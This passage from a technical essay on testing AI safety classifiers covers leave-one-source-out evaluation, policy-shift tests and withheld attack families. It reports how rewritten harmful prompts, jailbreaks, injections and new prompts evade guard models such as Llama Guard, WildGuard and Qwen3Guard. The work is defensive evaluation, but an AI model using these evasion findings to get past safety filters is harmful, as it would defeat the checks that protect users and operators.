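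Exchangeability is the harder assumption to defend, because public datasets are not a random sample of the places where a classifier will run. Researchers publish what they can collect and share. LLMail comes from a public attack challenge, and AdvBench is an easily reused list of plain harmful requests. A company's real traffic may contain long work documents, its own tool formats and attacks adapted to its filter. Fomin's sources are not a sample of such traffic, and no formula can correct for that.

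Fomin similarly notes that leave-one-source-out testing understates the gap in deployment if the datasets share a methodology, and that the error could go either way if they don't resemble production traffic. The prediction interval therefore applies to another public dataset of the same general kind. Extending it to a deployment requires a separate argument about how similar the deployment is to those datasets.

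### Checking the estimates against a real new source

Leinonen and colleagues tested how good these estimates are in their study of heart recordings. They had 103,438 recordings from five sources and trained four kinds of model to recognise 16 diagnoses and normal sinus rhythm. For each model they went through the following steps:

1. Set one source aside as the target.
2. Estimate the model's AUC from the other four sources, once with random four-fold cross-validation and once by leaving out each of the four in turn.
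3. Train a final model on all four sources and measure its AUC on the target.
4. Subtract the measured AUC from each estimate.

Each source served once as the target, so each method produced five errors per model. The table gives their mean (the bias) and standard deviation in AUC points, averaged over the diagnoses. A positive bias means the estimate was too optimistic.

| Model | Bias, random folds | SD | Bias, leave-source-out | SD |
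|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +11.2 | 11.3 | −0.6 | 13.7 |
| Transformer | +4.0 | 2.6 | −3.0 | 3.4 |
| Logistic regression | +4.7 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +6.8 | 3.3 | +0.4 | 2.6 |

Random folds overestimated every model's performance, while leaving out sources gave estimates with an average error close to zero. The leave-source-out errors varied more for three of the four models, but the root mean square error, which combines bias and variability, was lower than with random folds for all four. This was also true when the researchers pooled the diagnoses into one AUC.

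These biases are estimated from only five targets. For the residual network, the 95% interval extends about 17 points either side of −0.6, so that model's result alone can't show that the method is unbiased. Agreement between the models helps somewhat, but they were all tested on the same five targets. Over 70% of the recordings come from China, so the sources aren't a random sample of the world's hospitals.

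For someone with a single leave-source-out estimate, the size of the individual errors matters more than the average bias. With four sources, the estimates typically differed from the AUC on the next source by 3 to 14 points, depending on the model. Performance also depends on which source is the target. In a separate experiment that trained on one source at a time, the models often did best on the recordings from Shandong, and some scored higher there than random cross-validation on their training source had predicted.

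### Why leaving out a source can be pessimistic

Each fold trains on K − 1 sources, but the final model trains on all K and will probably be a little better than the models tested. Random cross-validation also trains on less data, but using 10 or 20 folds mostly fixes this. Leave-one-source-out testing can't have more folds than sources. Leinonen and colleagues warn that with two or three hospitals, removing one could take away much of the variety in the training data. They still prefer an estimate that is too low to one that is too high, which seems right for a safety filter as well.

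Their own results show little sign of pessimism. Across four models and two ways of averaging AUC, four of the eight estimates were too low and four were too high. Only the transformer's were noticeably too low, by 2 to 3 points.

With 17 sources, withholding one usually matters less, unless it is the only source of its kind. Without Mosscap, Fomin's probe had hardly any password-extraction attacks to train on, but it still caught 79.4% of those in Mosscap. The final classifier would train on about 10,000 such attacks, so it would probably do better on a new collection of them. A tester can check whether the leave-one-source-out result underestimates the final classifier by training on random sets of 4, 8, 12 and 16 sources. If the average score on withheld sources is still rising at 16, the final classifier should do slightly better than that result.

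### Folds share most of their training data

The interval of 51% to 95% also assumes that the six recalls are independent, which is not quite true. Any two folds in a 17-source benchmark share 15 of their 16 training sources, so if those shared sources happen to be especially useful for training, both recalls go up.

Afendras and Markatou show what this does to the usual calculation. Suppose that each fold's score has variance σ² and that any two scores have covariance C. The variance of their average is then

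σ²/K + (K − 1)C/K

The usual estimate of the mean's variance is the sample variance of the K scores divided by K. But the sample variance estimates σ² − C, because whatever the folds share moves their scores together and adds nothing to their spread. The estimate is therefore too small by C on average. If the six recalls had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error of their mean would be 11.2 points instead of 8.6, and the 95% interval would widen from ±22 points to ±29.

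We can't determine C from the scores alone. Afendras and Markatou prove that no unbiased estimator of the variance exists in their setting, and Geras and Sutton prove the same in theirs. Geras and Sutton also report that covariances between sources are almost always positive in practice, and they offer two biased estimators that work much better than earlier ones.

However, Geras and Sutton's variance shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows, even if the number of sources stays the same, so it leaves out variation due to which sources the researchers happened to collect. Their formulas would give standard errors of about 0.5 and 0.8 points for Fomin's six recalls, but these are not suitable error bars for a new source.

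### Resampling sources and random-effects models

A *bootstrap over sources* avoids assuming normality. The tester draws six sources at random from the six, allowing repeats, averages their recalls, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of these averages. The tester needs to draw whole sources, because drawing individual examples reproduces the misleading interval of plus or minus 0.6 points.

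With six sources, the bootstrap interval is roughly 58% to 88%, narrower than the 51% to 95% from the t formula. The bootstrap interval is too narrow because it doesn't account for how poorly six values determine the spread. It also can't draw a source harder than HarmBench, and about a third of the resamples leave HarmBench out altogether.

This version also keeps the trained classifiers fixed. A fuller bootstrap would retrain them on each new draw of sources, which takes far more computing. If a draw contains LLMail twice, the tester must withhold both copies together so that the classifier doesn't train on the same emails it is tested on.

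A *random-effects model* separates real differences between sources from sampling noise within them. It writes the recall on source i as

rᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

where μ is the average over all possible sources, uᵢ is how far source i truly differs from it, and eᵢ is the noise from testing on a limited number of examples. The uᵢ have variance τ², which the model estimates, and the variance of eᵢ is about rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)/nᵢ. Each source gets a weight of 1 / (τ² + Var(eᵢ)).

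The model changes almost nothing for Fomin's six sources. Sampling noise is at most 2.5 points (on HarmBench), while τ is about 21, so the weights are nearly equal and the estimate is again 73%. The model helps more when some sources are tiny, like the skill benchmark's collection with only 21 malicious skills, because a simple standard deviation would count sampling noise as a real difference between sources.

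Adding the type of attack to the model would probably not narrow the prediction interval much, because Fomin found that recall varied more within attack types than between them. Recall ranged over 36 points among the indirect-injection sources and differed by 23 points between the two jailbreak collections. The benchmark also has at most three sources devoted to any one type of attack, and only one for password extraction, which is far too few to estimate the spread within a type.

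### Tests with few sources

Comparing two classifiers is easier than predicting one classifier's score, because both are tested on the same sources and much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Miller recommends analysing paired differences for this reason. For withheld sources, the tester subtracts one classifier's score from the other's on each source and analyses the K differences.

The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the losses. If neither classifier is better, each difference is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so all 2^K patterns of signs across the K sources are equally likely. The two most extreme patterns are all gains and all losses, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^K.

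| Sources | p if all gain | p if only the smallest change is a loss | p if only the largest change is a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.13 |

With five sources, no result can reach the usual 0.05 level, however large the gains or however many examples each source contains, so a p-value above 0.05 is no evidence that the classifiers are equally good. With nine sources, a result can reach that level, but one large loss is enough to prevent it even if the other eight sources show smaller gains. A low p-value doesn't mean a large effect, since nine gains of 0.1 points each give the same p-value, 0.004, as nine gains of 20 points.

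The test also assumes that the differences are independent. Fomin compared withholding single datasets with withholding whole categories, such as all five benign datasets at once, and reports p < 0.001 from a sign test over 16 datasets. A sign test counts only the direction of each difference, so a p-value this low means that at least 15 of the 16 went the same way. But when a whole category is withheld, one classifier scores every dataset in it. If that classifier is unusually poor, the results on all those datasets get worse together, so the 16 differences provide less evidence than 16 independent ones would.

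Fomin compares removing the 16 source directions with removing random directions on the same 17 sources, and reports p < 10⁻¹⁰ for the difference in lost accuracy. This is good evidence that the source directions matter more than random ones in this benchmark. But the effect varied so much from source to source that we can infer little from the p-value about the average effect on new sources.

Fomin's comparison of logistic regression with a small neural network shows how much the two kinds of uncertainty can differ. For pooled AUC, the example-level 95% intervals are 0.911 to 0.915 for logistic regression and 0.839 to 0.843 for the neural network, so logistic regression seems clearly better. But in accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, the neural network did better on 11 of the 17 sources, logistic regression did better on four, and they tied on two. Logistic regression was ahead by 0.9 points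 on average, mostly because of a 25.6-point lead on LLMail. With sources as the unit of analysis, the 95% interval for that average is −2.9 to 4.7 points, and the Wilcoxon p-value is about 0.5. AUC and accuracy measure different things, so the two results don't contradict each other, but we can't tell from these 17 sources which classifier would be more accurate on the next one.

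## Do withheld sources test whether a classifier can apply a new policy?

Withholding a source can show whether a classifier works on new text, but it is a poor test of whether the classifier can apply a new policy. Most of the classifiers discussed so far, such as probes and fine-tuned text classifiers, can't do this without retraining, because their only input is the prompt and their policy comes from the labels in their training data. Some guard models take a written policy as input along with the text, so an operator can give them a new rule at any time.

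### What success and failure mean

If the labellers of the withheld source followed the same policy as those of the training sources, the test doesn't include a new policy, so a high score isn't evidence that the classifier can apply one. If they followed a different policy, a low score may mean that the classifier applied the old one correctly.

Suppose two policies give different labels to 12% of the items in a source. A classifier that applies the first policy perfectly will score 88% against the second policy's labels. Its errors will all be misses if only the second policy forbids the disputed items, as with the insults in the earlier chat-log example, and all false alarms if only the first policy forbids them. In the false-alarm case, if the source has 1,000 items and 300 are harmful under the second policy, the classifier will have a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of 17%.

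Real classifiers also make mistakes under their own policy. Let e be the share of items that a classifier gets wrong under the old policy, d the share on which the policies disagree, and o the share that falls into both groups. Its error rate under the new policy is then

e + d − 2o

The overlap o is subtracted twice because a mistake on an item that the two policies label differently gives the right answer under the new policy. If e is 10%, d is 12% and the two are independent, the error rate is 19.6%. A tester can't tell from that figure alone how much of the error comes from the difference between the policies and how much comes from the classifier.

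Changing the threshold is sometimes enough to apply a new policy. If the new policy is simply stricter about insults, a classifier that ranks insults by severity can rank them correctly under both policies, and the operator only has to lower the threshold. But no threshold will help if the new policy forbids something the old one ignored, such as medical advice.

The most direct way to separate the two causes is to label a sample of the withheld source twice, once under its own policy and once under the training policy. The share of labels that change estimates d. The classifier's score against the training-policy labels measures how well it handles the new text.

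### Public datasets and their unstated rules

Double labelling requires both policies in writing, and dataset makers often don't publish theirs. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) reports that most public benchmarks do not disclose their labelling guidelines, and that some policies amount to little more than "label hate speech". UnsafeBench, an image benchmark, has no explicit policy, so Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave the models OpenAI's content policy instead in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. A model could therefore follow its instructions exactly and still disagree with the labels.

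Even datasets with clear categories divide up harm differently. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, combined nine safety datasets into a benchmark called GuardZoo. One of the nine, WildGuardMix, has a category for violence and physical harm. BeaverTails groups violence with aiding and abetting, and ToxicChat has only a yes-or-no label instead of harm categories. The labels in PolicyGuardBench, the web-agent benchmark whose websites Wen and colleagues withheld one at a time, show whether an agent broke a stated rule. An agent that deletes emails without permission may be unsafe by that standard, although nothing in the text is toxic.

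Mo and colleagues dealt with these differences by relabelling all 32,460 examples under one set of 15 categories. Three language models from different companies labelled each example independently. Mo and colleagues kept the models' label for the 20,133 examples where all three agreed on both safety and categories. Human annotators decided the other 12,327, or 38%. That 38% includes any examples that all three models called unsafe but put in different categories, so it doesn't measure how often they disagreed about safety.

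Relabelling removes most of the rule shift between sources. When Mo and colleagues withheld ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset, the labels followed the same written categories as the training data, so a fall in performance is much easier to attribute to the new text. These are the results for three guard models trained on the other seven sources, one of them the authors' own RouteGuard, which sends each conversation to specialised classifiers:

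| Model | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, withheld sources | F1, familiar sources | F1, withheld sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard-8B | 89.2% | 87.1% | 0.915 | 0.663 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 88.2% | 84.8% | 0.905 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 89.0% | 81.5% | 0.913 | 0.369 |

F1 fell far more than accuracy, mostly because the share of unsafe examples changed. The published accuracies and F1 scores imply that about 60% of the familiar test examples are unsafe, compared with 15% to 24% of the withheld ones. If RouteGuard's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same and the unsafe share fell to 20%, its F1 would still drop to about 0.7. The changed mix does not explain Qwen3Guard's low recall, however. Its scores imply that it caught at most about 35% of the unsafe examples in the withheld sources.

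The same three models and adjudication process relabelled every source, so a classifier that has learnt their labelling habits keeps that advantage on the withheld sources, as it does on PolicyGuardBench's five websites. The new labels also don't measure how well a classifier would apply ToxicChat's original rule, which might be closer to what some operators want. Mo and colleagues describe their test as one of source-level shift that does not cover every shift in real use. It doesn't test new policies, because it uses only one policy.

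### From a broad rule to a narrow one

Sometimes the new policy covers only part of the old one. In *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, Gajewska (2026) trained two Polish language models, BERT and HerBERT, on 800 comments from BAN-PL, a collection of harmful and offensive content from the site Wykop. She then tested whether they could detect misogyny in 174 Facebook comments about a controversy involving Anna Lewandowska, a Polish public figure.

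| Model | Macro-F1, trained and tested on BAN-PL | Trained on BAN-PL, tested on misogyny | Trained and tested on misogyny |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.875 | 0.568 | 0.753 |
| HerBERT | 0.830 | 0.507 | 0.760 |

Gajewska measures the transfer gap as the difference between the first and second columns, which is 0.307 for BERT and 0.323 for HerBERT. But those columns use different test sets, and the misogyny comments seem harder. Comparing the second column with the third keeps the test comments the same and gives smaller gaps of 0.185 for BERT and 0.253 for HerBERT.

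If the broad policy counts misogyny as harmful, then missing a misogynistic comment is an error under both policies. A false alarm may be an error only under the misogyny policy, because a crude insult unrelated to gender is harmful under BAN-PL's policy but neutral in the misogyny dataset. The published scores imply that HerBERT flagged roughly two-thirds of the neutral comments and 72% of the misogynistic or stereotyping ones, while BERT flagged about 27% and 43%, respectively. A correctly applied broad policy could therefore explain many of HerBERT's errors, but it can't explain why BERT missed more than half of the comments it should have flagged. Those misses more likely come from the new platform and topic, or from misogyny that contains no obvious slur.

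Two ready-made Polish safety classifiers, neither trained on the misogyny data, did better, with macro-F1 scores of 0.686 (HerBERT-Guard) and 0.632 (Bielik-Guard). Gajewska suggests that broader safety training transfers better, which is plausible. But Bielik-Guard's training data also has a category for hate and aggression that explicitly covers gender, so misogyny was hardly a new policy for it.

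The labels also limit the accuracy a model can reach. Two language models labelled the comments, and an expert decided the cases where they disagreed. When an expert independently labelled 100 comments, the expert's labels matched GPT-5.5's on 79% and Grok-4.3's on 73%. The models trained on misogyny reached about 76% accuracy, which may therefore be close to the best these labels allow.

### Five policies for the same images

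The clearest evidence on label disagreement comes from tests that apply different policies to the same content. Piao and colleagues built their benchmark, SafeEditBench, by taking unsafe images and using an image editor to change only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. The benchmark has about 120 images, half of them edited. Human annotators labelled every image under five policies, from L1, which allows everything, to L5, the strictest, which forbids even a kiss. The share of images labelled unsafe ranges from 0% under L1 to 59% under L5, so a perfect classifier for either policy would be only 41% accurate under the other.

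Piao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on one policy at a time. The table gives accuracy for L1, where F1 has no value because nothing is unsafe, and F1 for the other four:

| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuned on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

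The second row is weak evidence because every training label under L1 is "safe", so the model had nothing to learn except to answer "safe" every time. Llama Guard, which was not trained on these policies, shows a similar pattern, scoring 100 on L1 and 0 on L2, L3 and L5.

The model fine-tuned on L5 is more informative, because it still flagged 59.3% of the images under L1, which allows everything. That is almost exactly the share that L5 forbids, so the model seems to have learnt L5's verdicts and kept giving them when the written policy changed. But fine-tuning can't be the whole cause, since the original model already flagged 52.5% of the images under L1. The wording of L1 may be part of the cause, because it mentions that speech can still break other policies.

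A high score under one policy also has to be compared with a baseline. Flagging every image would give an F1 of 0.74 under L5, so the original model's 0.703 is no evidence that it can apply a strict policy.

### Withholding the policy as well as the text

Testing a guard model on new policies requires withholding policies from training. Chakrabarti and colleagues did this for CoPE-A-9B, which reads a policy and a text and outputs 1 or 0. In each of seven areas of harm, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, they wrote a moderate policy and four variants that ranged from permissive to strict. In some areas they also made smaller changes, such as removing one group from the list that a hate-speech policy protects. They labelled the same texts under each version, so the training data contains identical texts with opposite labels, and a model can't fit the data without using the policy.

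For the test, they set aside a random set of texts and a random set of policy versions. CoPE reached an F1 of 0.88 to 0.91 on hate speech, toxicity, sexual content and self-harm, but only 0.73 on harassment. They also tested it on Ethos, an outside hate-speech dataset with a differently worded policy. The comparison with two guard models that have fixed categories is revealing:

| Test | CoPE-A-9B | LlamaGuard3-8B | ShieldGemma-9B |
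|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, withheld policy versions | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Hate speech, Ethos | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Chakrabarti and colleagues take the Ethos score as a sign of strong generalisation to unseen policies, but models that can't easily adopt a new policy scored almost as well. A model can apparently do well on Ethos without using the details of the policy.

The withheld policy versions are a better test, and CoPE's lead on them is large. But they come from the same pool as the training versions and cover the same seven areas, and some probably differ from a training version by a single clause. If a withheld version and its nearest training version disagree on 5% of the texts, a model that applied the training version would still be 95% accurate. This is the reverse of the 12% example, because the model can ignore the policy change and still score well. It would help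 to report a separate score for the texts that the two versions label differently. CoPE may also benefit from having learnt how its makers label, since the same GPT-4-based tool and reviewers produced the training and test labels.

The test does support a narrower claim, which matches the purpose of the training method. Chakrabarti and colleagues expect a model trained on a broad and a narrow hate-speech policy to handle any policy in between. A policy on an eighth area, such as medical advice, would be a harder test.

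Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, take a different approach and store each policy as a separate object. A language model encodes the policy's description, and a second component turns the result into a subspace, which is a small set of directions in a larger space. If the columns of U are those directions and z is a vector of length 1 that represents a prompt and its reply, the evidence that the case falls under the policy is

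‖Uᵀz‖²

The score is 1 if z lies entirely within the policy's subspace and 0 if it is at right angles to it. In three dimensions, for example, if a policy's subspace covers the first two axes, a case at (0.6, 0, 0.8) scores 0.36 for that policy. A final component turns the scores for all the policies into a verdict of safe or unsafe, without using the text again.

An operator can add a policy by encoding its description, without changing the evidence scores for the old policies. Bei and colleagues then align the new policy using a few labelled examples. This is sensible for deployment, but a test score then partly measures adaptation to those examples, as with target examples from a withheld source. A strict test would withhold a whole taxonomy (one dataset's full set of policies and its examples), add the policies from their descriptions, and report the scores before and after alignment.

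### Training on the benchmark's own policies

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) show in *UNIGUARD* how misleading it can be to test on policies from a familiar benchmark. They rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and a record of an agent's actions. They trained a small guard model, UniGuard-0.6B, on these versions without any written policies from the test benchmarks. In a second experiment, they added training data based on policies from the training part of PolicyGuardBench. The other two benchmarks in the table are ATBench, which contains agents' actions, and DynaBench, which gives the model a different policy to apply in each example.

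| Benchmark | F1 without the added policies | F1 with the added policies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench | 64.78 | 70.26 | 5.48 |
| DynaBench | 74.93 | 75.32 | 0.39 |
| ATBench | 66.40 | 66.54 | 0.14 |

The extra data produced a large gain on PolicyGuardBench but only about a fourteenth of that gain on DynaBench, which also requires the model to follow policies. Pham and colleagues expected the large gain because the training and test policies in PolicyGuardBench belong to the same domain. The model mostly gained familiarity with that domain, so anyone who tested only on PolicyGuardBench would overestimate how much the extra data had improved its ability to follow policies.

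Models built for written policies show the same pattern. On PolicyGuardBench, PolicyGuard-4B, which comes from the benchmark's makers, scored 87.6, and DynaGuard, a guard model for user-defined policies, scored 59.3. On DynaBench, which comes from DynaGuard's makers, DynaGuard scored 75.5 and PolicyGuard-4B scored 72.0.

Without any added policies, UniGuard scored 64.78, up from 4.26 for the model it started from. Much of this improvement could come from flagging more often, since the original model caught almost none of the violations. If about half the examples were violations, a program that flagged everything would score 66.7. F1 alone can't show whether the policy affected the answers, so the improvement isn't clear evidence that UniGuard got better at applying unseen policies.

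### Pairs in which only the policy changes

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, designed a test that a model can't pass without using the policy. The test uses *flip pairs*, each of which combines one image with two policies, one that allows the image and one that forbids it. For example, a policy for medical education may allow a picture with medical nudity, while a policy for a family service forbids it. The model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly under both policies.

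A classifier that ignores the policy gives the same answer under both policies, so it gets exactly one answer in every flip pair right. Its accuracy over the pairs is 50% and its pair score is zero, however good it is at recognising nudity. Guessing each answer separately at random would give a pair score of 25%. In an ordinary test with a withheld policy, the classifier that ignores the policy might score 88%, because the old and new policies agree on most items. Flip pairs use only the items on which the policies disagree, which makes them the strictest of these tests.

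Song and colleagues built the benchmark from 265 images and 28 policies across seven categories of risk. Each of its 2,000 prompts contains one policy from every category, and the correct answer is "unsafe" if any of the seven forbids the image. To produce the labels, they used three models to record facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting. A program then applied each policy to those facts, so an image's label changes only when a rule treats the same facts differently. Half the prompts use 16 policies from families in the training data for the team's own models, and half use 12 withheld policies.

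The *Policy Shift Score* first calculates the share of flip pairs that a model gets right for each combination of image and risk category, and then averages those shares. Here are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, withheld policies | Pair score, familiar policies | Pair score, withheld policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.1 | 52.3 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
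| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.2 | 58.0 | 32.1 | 22.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 70.1 | 78.3 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 86.6 | 61.1 | 79.0 | 50.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3 | 69.9 | 73.8 | 70.4 |

"Familiar" applies only to the two PolicyShiftGuard models, since the others were not trained on this benchmark. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard model for images, has an average F1 of 59.2 but an average pair score of only 3.2. A score so far below 25% means that it nearly always gave the same answer to both sides of a pair, so the policy had almost no effect. Its F1 is also lower than the roughly 67 it would get by flagging every prompt, since about half the prompts are unsafe.

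PolicyShiftGuard-7B has the highest pair score on the withheld policies, but Gemini is more accurate, at 78.3% to 69.9%. PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy was 16 points lower than on the familiar policies, while Gemini's was 8 points higher. This is easy to miss in the averages over familiar and withheld policies, because PolicyShiftGuard-7B leads on accuracy, F1 and pair score. A tester should report both accuracy and pair score, which can differ this much because the pair score weights every combination of image and category equally, however many prompts it has.

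The withheld policies are also only partly new. They cover the same seven risk categories as the training policies and rely on the same kinds of facts about an image. The test format was not new either, because Song and colleagues had trained their models on flip pairs with other images and policies. Part of the training loss rewarded a higher "unsafe" score under the policy that forbids the image. Without that part, the 7B model's average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2, so training on pairs evidently works for this task.

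Flip pairs catch a model that ignores the policy, but they can miss one that ignores the image. A model that answered "unsafe" whenever a policy sounded strict could pass many pairs without using the image. To rule this out, a tester also needs pairs in which the policy stays the same and a small change to the image reverses the correct answer, as with the edited images in SafeEditBench. A combined test would show two versions of an image under two policies and give credit only if all four answers were right.

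The same method would work for text. CoPE's data contains identical texts with opposite labels under different policies, so its developers could calculate a pair score from their existing predictions.

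## Do withheld sources test for new kinds of attack?

Withholding a source tests for a new kind of attack only if the source contains one. If a classifier was trained on several sets of role-play jailbreaks, withholding another such set tests it on a technique that was already in its training data. Withholding a source still seems better suited to testing for new attacks than for new policies, because a new attack changes the text, whereas a new policy changes which label a text should get.

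A test can withhold one source, a family of attacks that share a technique, everything recorded after a certain date, or the response of an attacker who adapts to the classifier:

| Withheld | What the test measures | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| One source | Detection in a new collection | Techniques that the other sources already cover, or that no source contains |
| An attack family | Detection of a technique missing from training | New collections, if training and test data come from the same datasets |
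| Everything after a date | Detection of the attacks people used next | Attacks that nobody recorded, and attackers who study this classifier |
| An adaptive attacker's response | Resistance to someone who can change the attack after it fails | Attackers with more time, skill or knowledge than the testers |

### Withholding a whole category

Fomin compared withholding single datasets with withholding whole categories, using the same kind of probe on Llama-3.1-8B. The figures are accuracies:

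| Category | Sources | Withheld one at a time | Withheld together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | AdvBench, HarmBench | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | WildJailbreak, Yanismiraoui | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign text | Five all-benign datasets | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The large fall on plain harmful requests happened because AdvBench and HarmBench have similar prompts, so when only one was withheld, the probe could still learn from the other. If the 44.6% counts every request equally, the probe could have caught at most 79% of AdvBench in the second test, even if it missed all of HarmBench, compared with 90.8% when HarmBench was in the training data.

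The small fall on jailbreaks doesn't show that the probe can detect a technique it wasn't trained on, because the training data still contained jailbreaks. Fomin classed Jayavibhav and Qualifire as mixed datasets and so kept them in training. Together they hold about 7,000 attacks, which Fomin describes as jailbreaks, role play and hijacked instructions. To withhold an attack family properly, a tester has to label each example by technique and remove the family from every dataset that contains it.

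The result for indirect injections fell by 0.7 points overall, but the changes on individual datasets were larger. Recall on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when BIPIA and InjecAgent were also missing from the training data, so average accuracy on the other two datasets must have dropped by about 7. Fomin suggests that removing BIPIA and InjecAgent took away a confusing signal. That is possible, but LLMail contains only attacks, so anything that raised the probe's scores in general would also have raised recall on LLMail. Measuring AUC against a fixed set of benign emails would show whether the probe also got better at ranking attacks above them.

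Small differences in this comparison mean little, because the two sets of results probably come from slightly different classifiers. Fomin's main results for the three injection sources average 67.7% when weighted by size, not 62.3%. The 26.5-point fall on plain requests is too large for a slight difference between classifiers to explain.

### New techniques in familiar datasets

Some studies withhold types of attack from training but train and test within the same datasets. Fomin describes TaskTracker, an earlier detector that also reads a language model's activations, as one example.

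A classifier can pass a test on a new kind of attack by learning how the dataset is built. In Fomin's version of BIPIA, for example, every injected instruction comes at the end of an email, table or piece of code. Suppose a tester trains on BIPIA injections that ask for one kind of task and tests on those that ask for another. A classifier that looks for an out-of-place final sentence would do well on both, but it would miss the same injection in the middle of an email.

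Source and attack family can vary separately, which gives four possible tests:

| | Familiar attack family | New attack family |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar source** | Random split | TaskTracker's design, as Fomin describes it |
| **New source** | Withholding WildJailbreak alone | Withholding Mosscap |

Mosscap supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks in Fomin's pool, so withholding it removes almost that entire attack family from the training data. The probe's 79.4% recall on Mosscap is therefore better evidence of how it handles new techniques than its 78.6% accuracy on WildJailbreak. A table of leave-one-source-out results would be easier to interpret if it marked the folds that also remove an attack family.

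*Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies how reliable injection detectors' confidence remains on new attacks. It uses one dataset for each type of change, such as BIPIA for indirect injection and Deepset for direct injection. If a detector does worse on BIPIA, the cause could be the indirect attacks or BIPIA's format. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) separates some of these changes by testing disguised attacks, new subject areas and new prompt structures with separate sets. It also keeps every paraphrase and disguised version of an example on the same side of the split.

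### Changing only the attack

The cleanest way to test an attack technique is to apply it to prompts the classifier can otherwise handle. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 benign ones on matching topics. They rewrote all 200 under 19 conditions that change how the text is written but not what it asks for, then ran the rewritten prompts through the guard models Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Because the requests stay the same, neither a new topic nor a new labelling rule can explain a change in the results.

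The two guards reacted very differently to some of the changes. Under one condition, Llama Guard blocked 85 of the 100 harmful prompts and WildGuard blocked none. An average over the 19 conditions would hide this difference, as would a withheld dataset that contained only one of those conditions.

Under another condition, WildGuard blocked 25 of the 100 rewritten harmful prompts, but this is no evidence that it recognised the harm in them. It also blocked 44 of 100 ordinary benign prompts when Zhang and colleagues put them into the template used for that condition, and 45 of the 100 when they used no template.

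Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to know why a rewritten attack gets past a guard. The guard may fail to recover the harmful content, or it may recover the content and still label the prompt "safe". To distinguish these cases, they trained a probe on the guard's activations for the original prompts and applied it, without retraining, to the rewritten ones. If the probe can still separate harmful from benign prompts, information about the harm has survived the rewriting.

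This test turned out to be easy to fool, and the controls removed most of the apparent findings:

| Controls applied so far | Llama Guard 3, conditions passing | WildGuard, conditions passing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 17 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Plus matching for prompt length | 6 | 7 |
| Plus a minimum score, set on text the guard's base model cannot decode | 4 | 4 |
| Plus withholding the requests themselves | 3 | 4 |

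Any test of a new technique needs the last control. The probe's training data contained no rewritten prompts, but it did contain the original of every one, so the probe could detect a rewritten prompt by its similarity to a request already labelled harmful. When Zhang and colleagues trained on half the requests and tested on rewritten versions of the other half, the highest AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.845. A tester who withholds an attack family but reuses the same underlying requests, as with the plain and GCG versions of AdvBench, risks inflating the score in the same way.

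After all the controls, one condition gave clear evidence that both guards had recovered harmful content without acting on it, at rates of 8 and 7 prompts per 100. The probe shows only that the information was present, not that the guard could have used it for its verdict. The study also covers just two guards and one set of English prompts. It tests only changes that the researchers chose, so it can't estimate how the guards would handle a technique nobody has thought of.

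### Newly written prompts

Researchers can also write new attacks that no developer can have trained on. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in the models' training data, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it.

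Accuracy exaggerates the gap for some models because the two sets have different class mixes. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are benign, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that passes nearly everything gets the public benign prompts right and has almost none to get right in the new set. The published figures allow a rough estimate of recall in each set, if each model handled the 10 new benign prompts as well as it handled benign prompts overall:

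| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |

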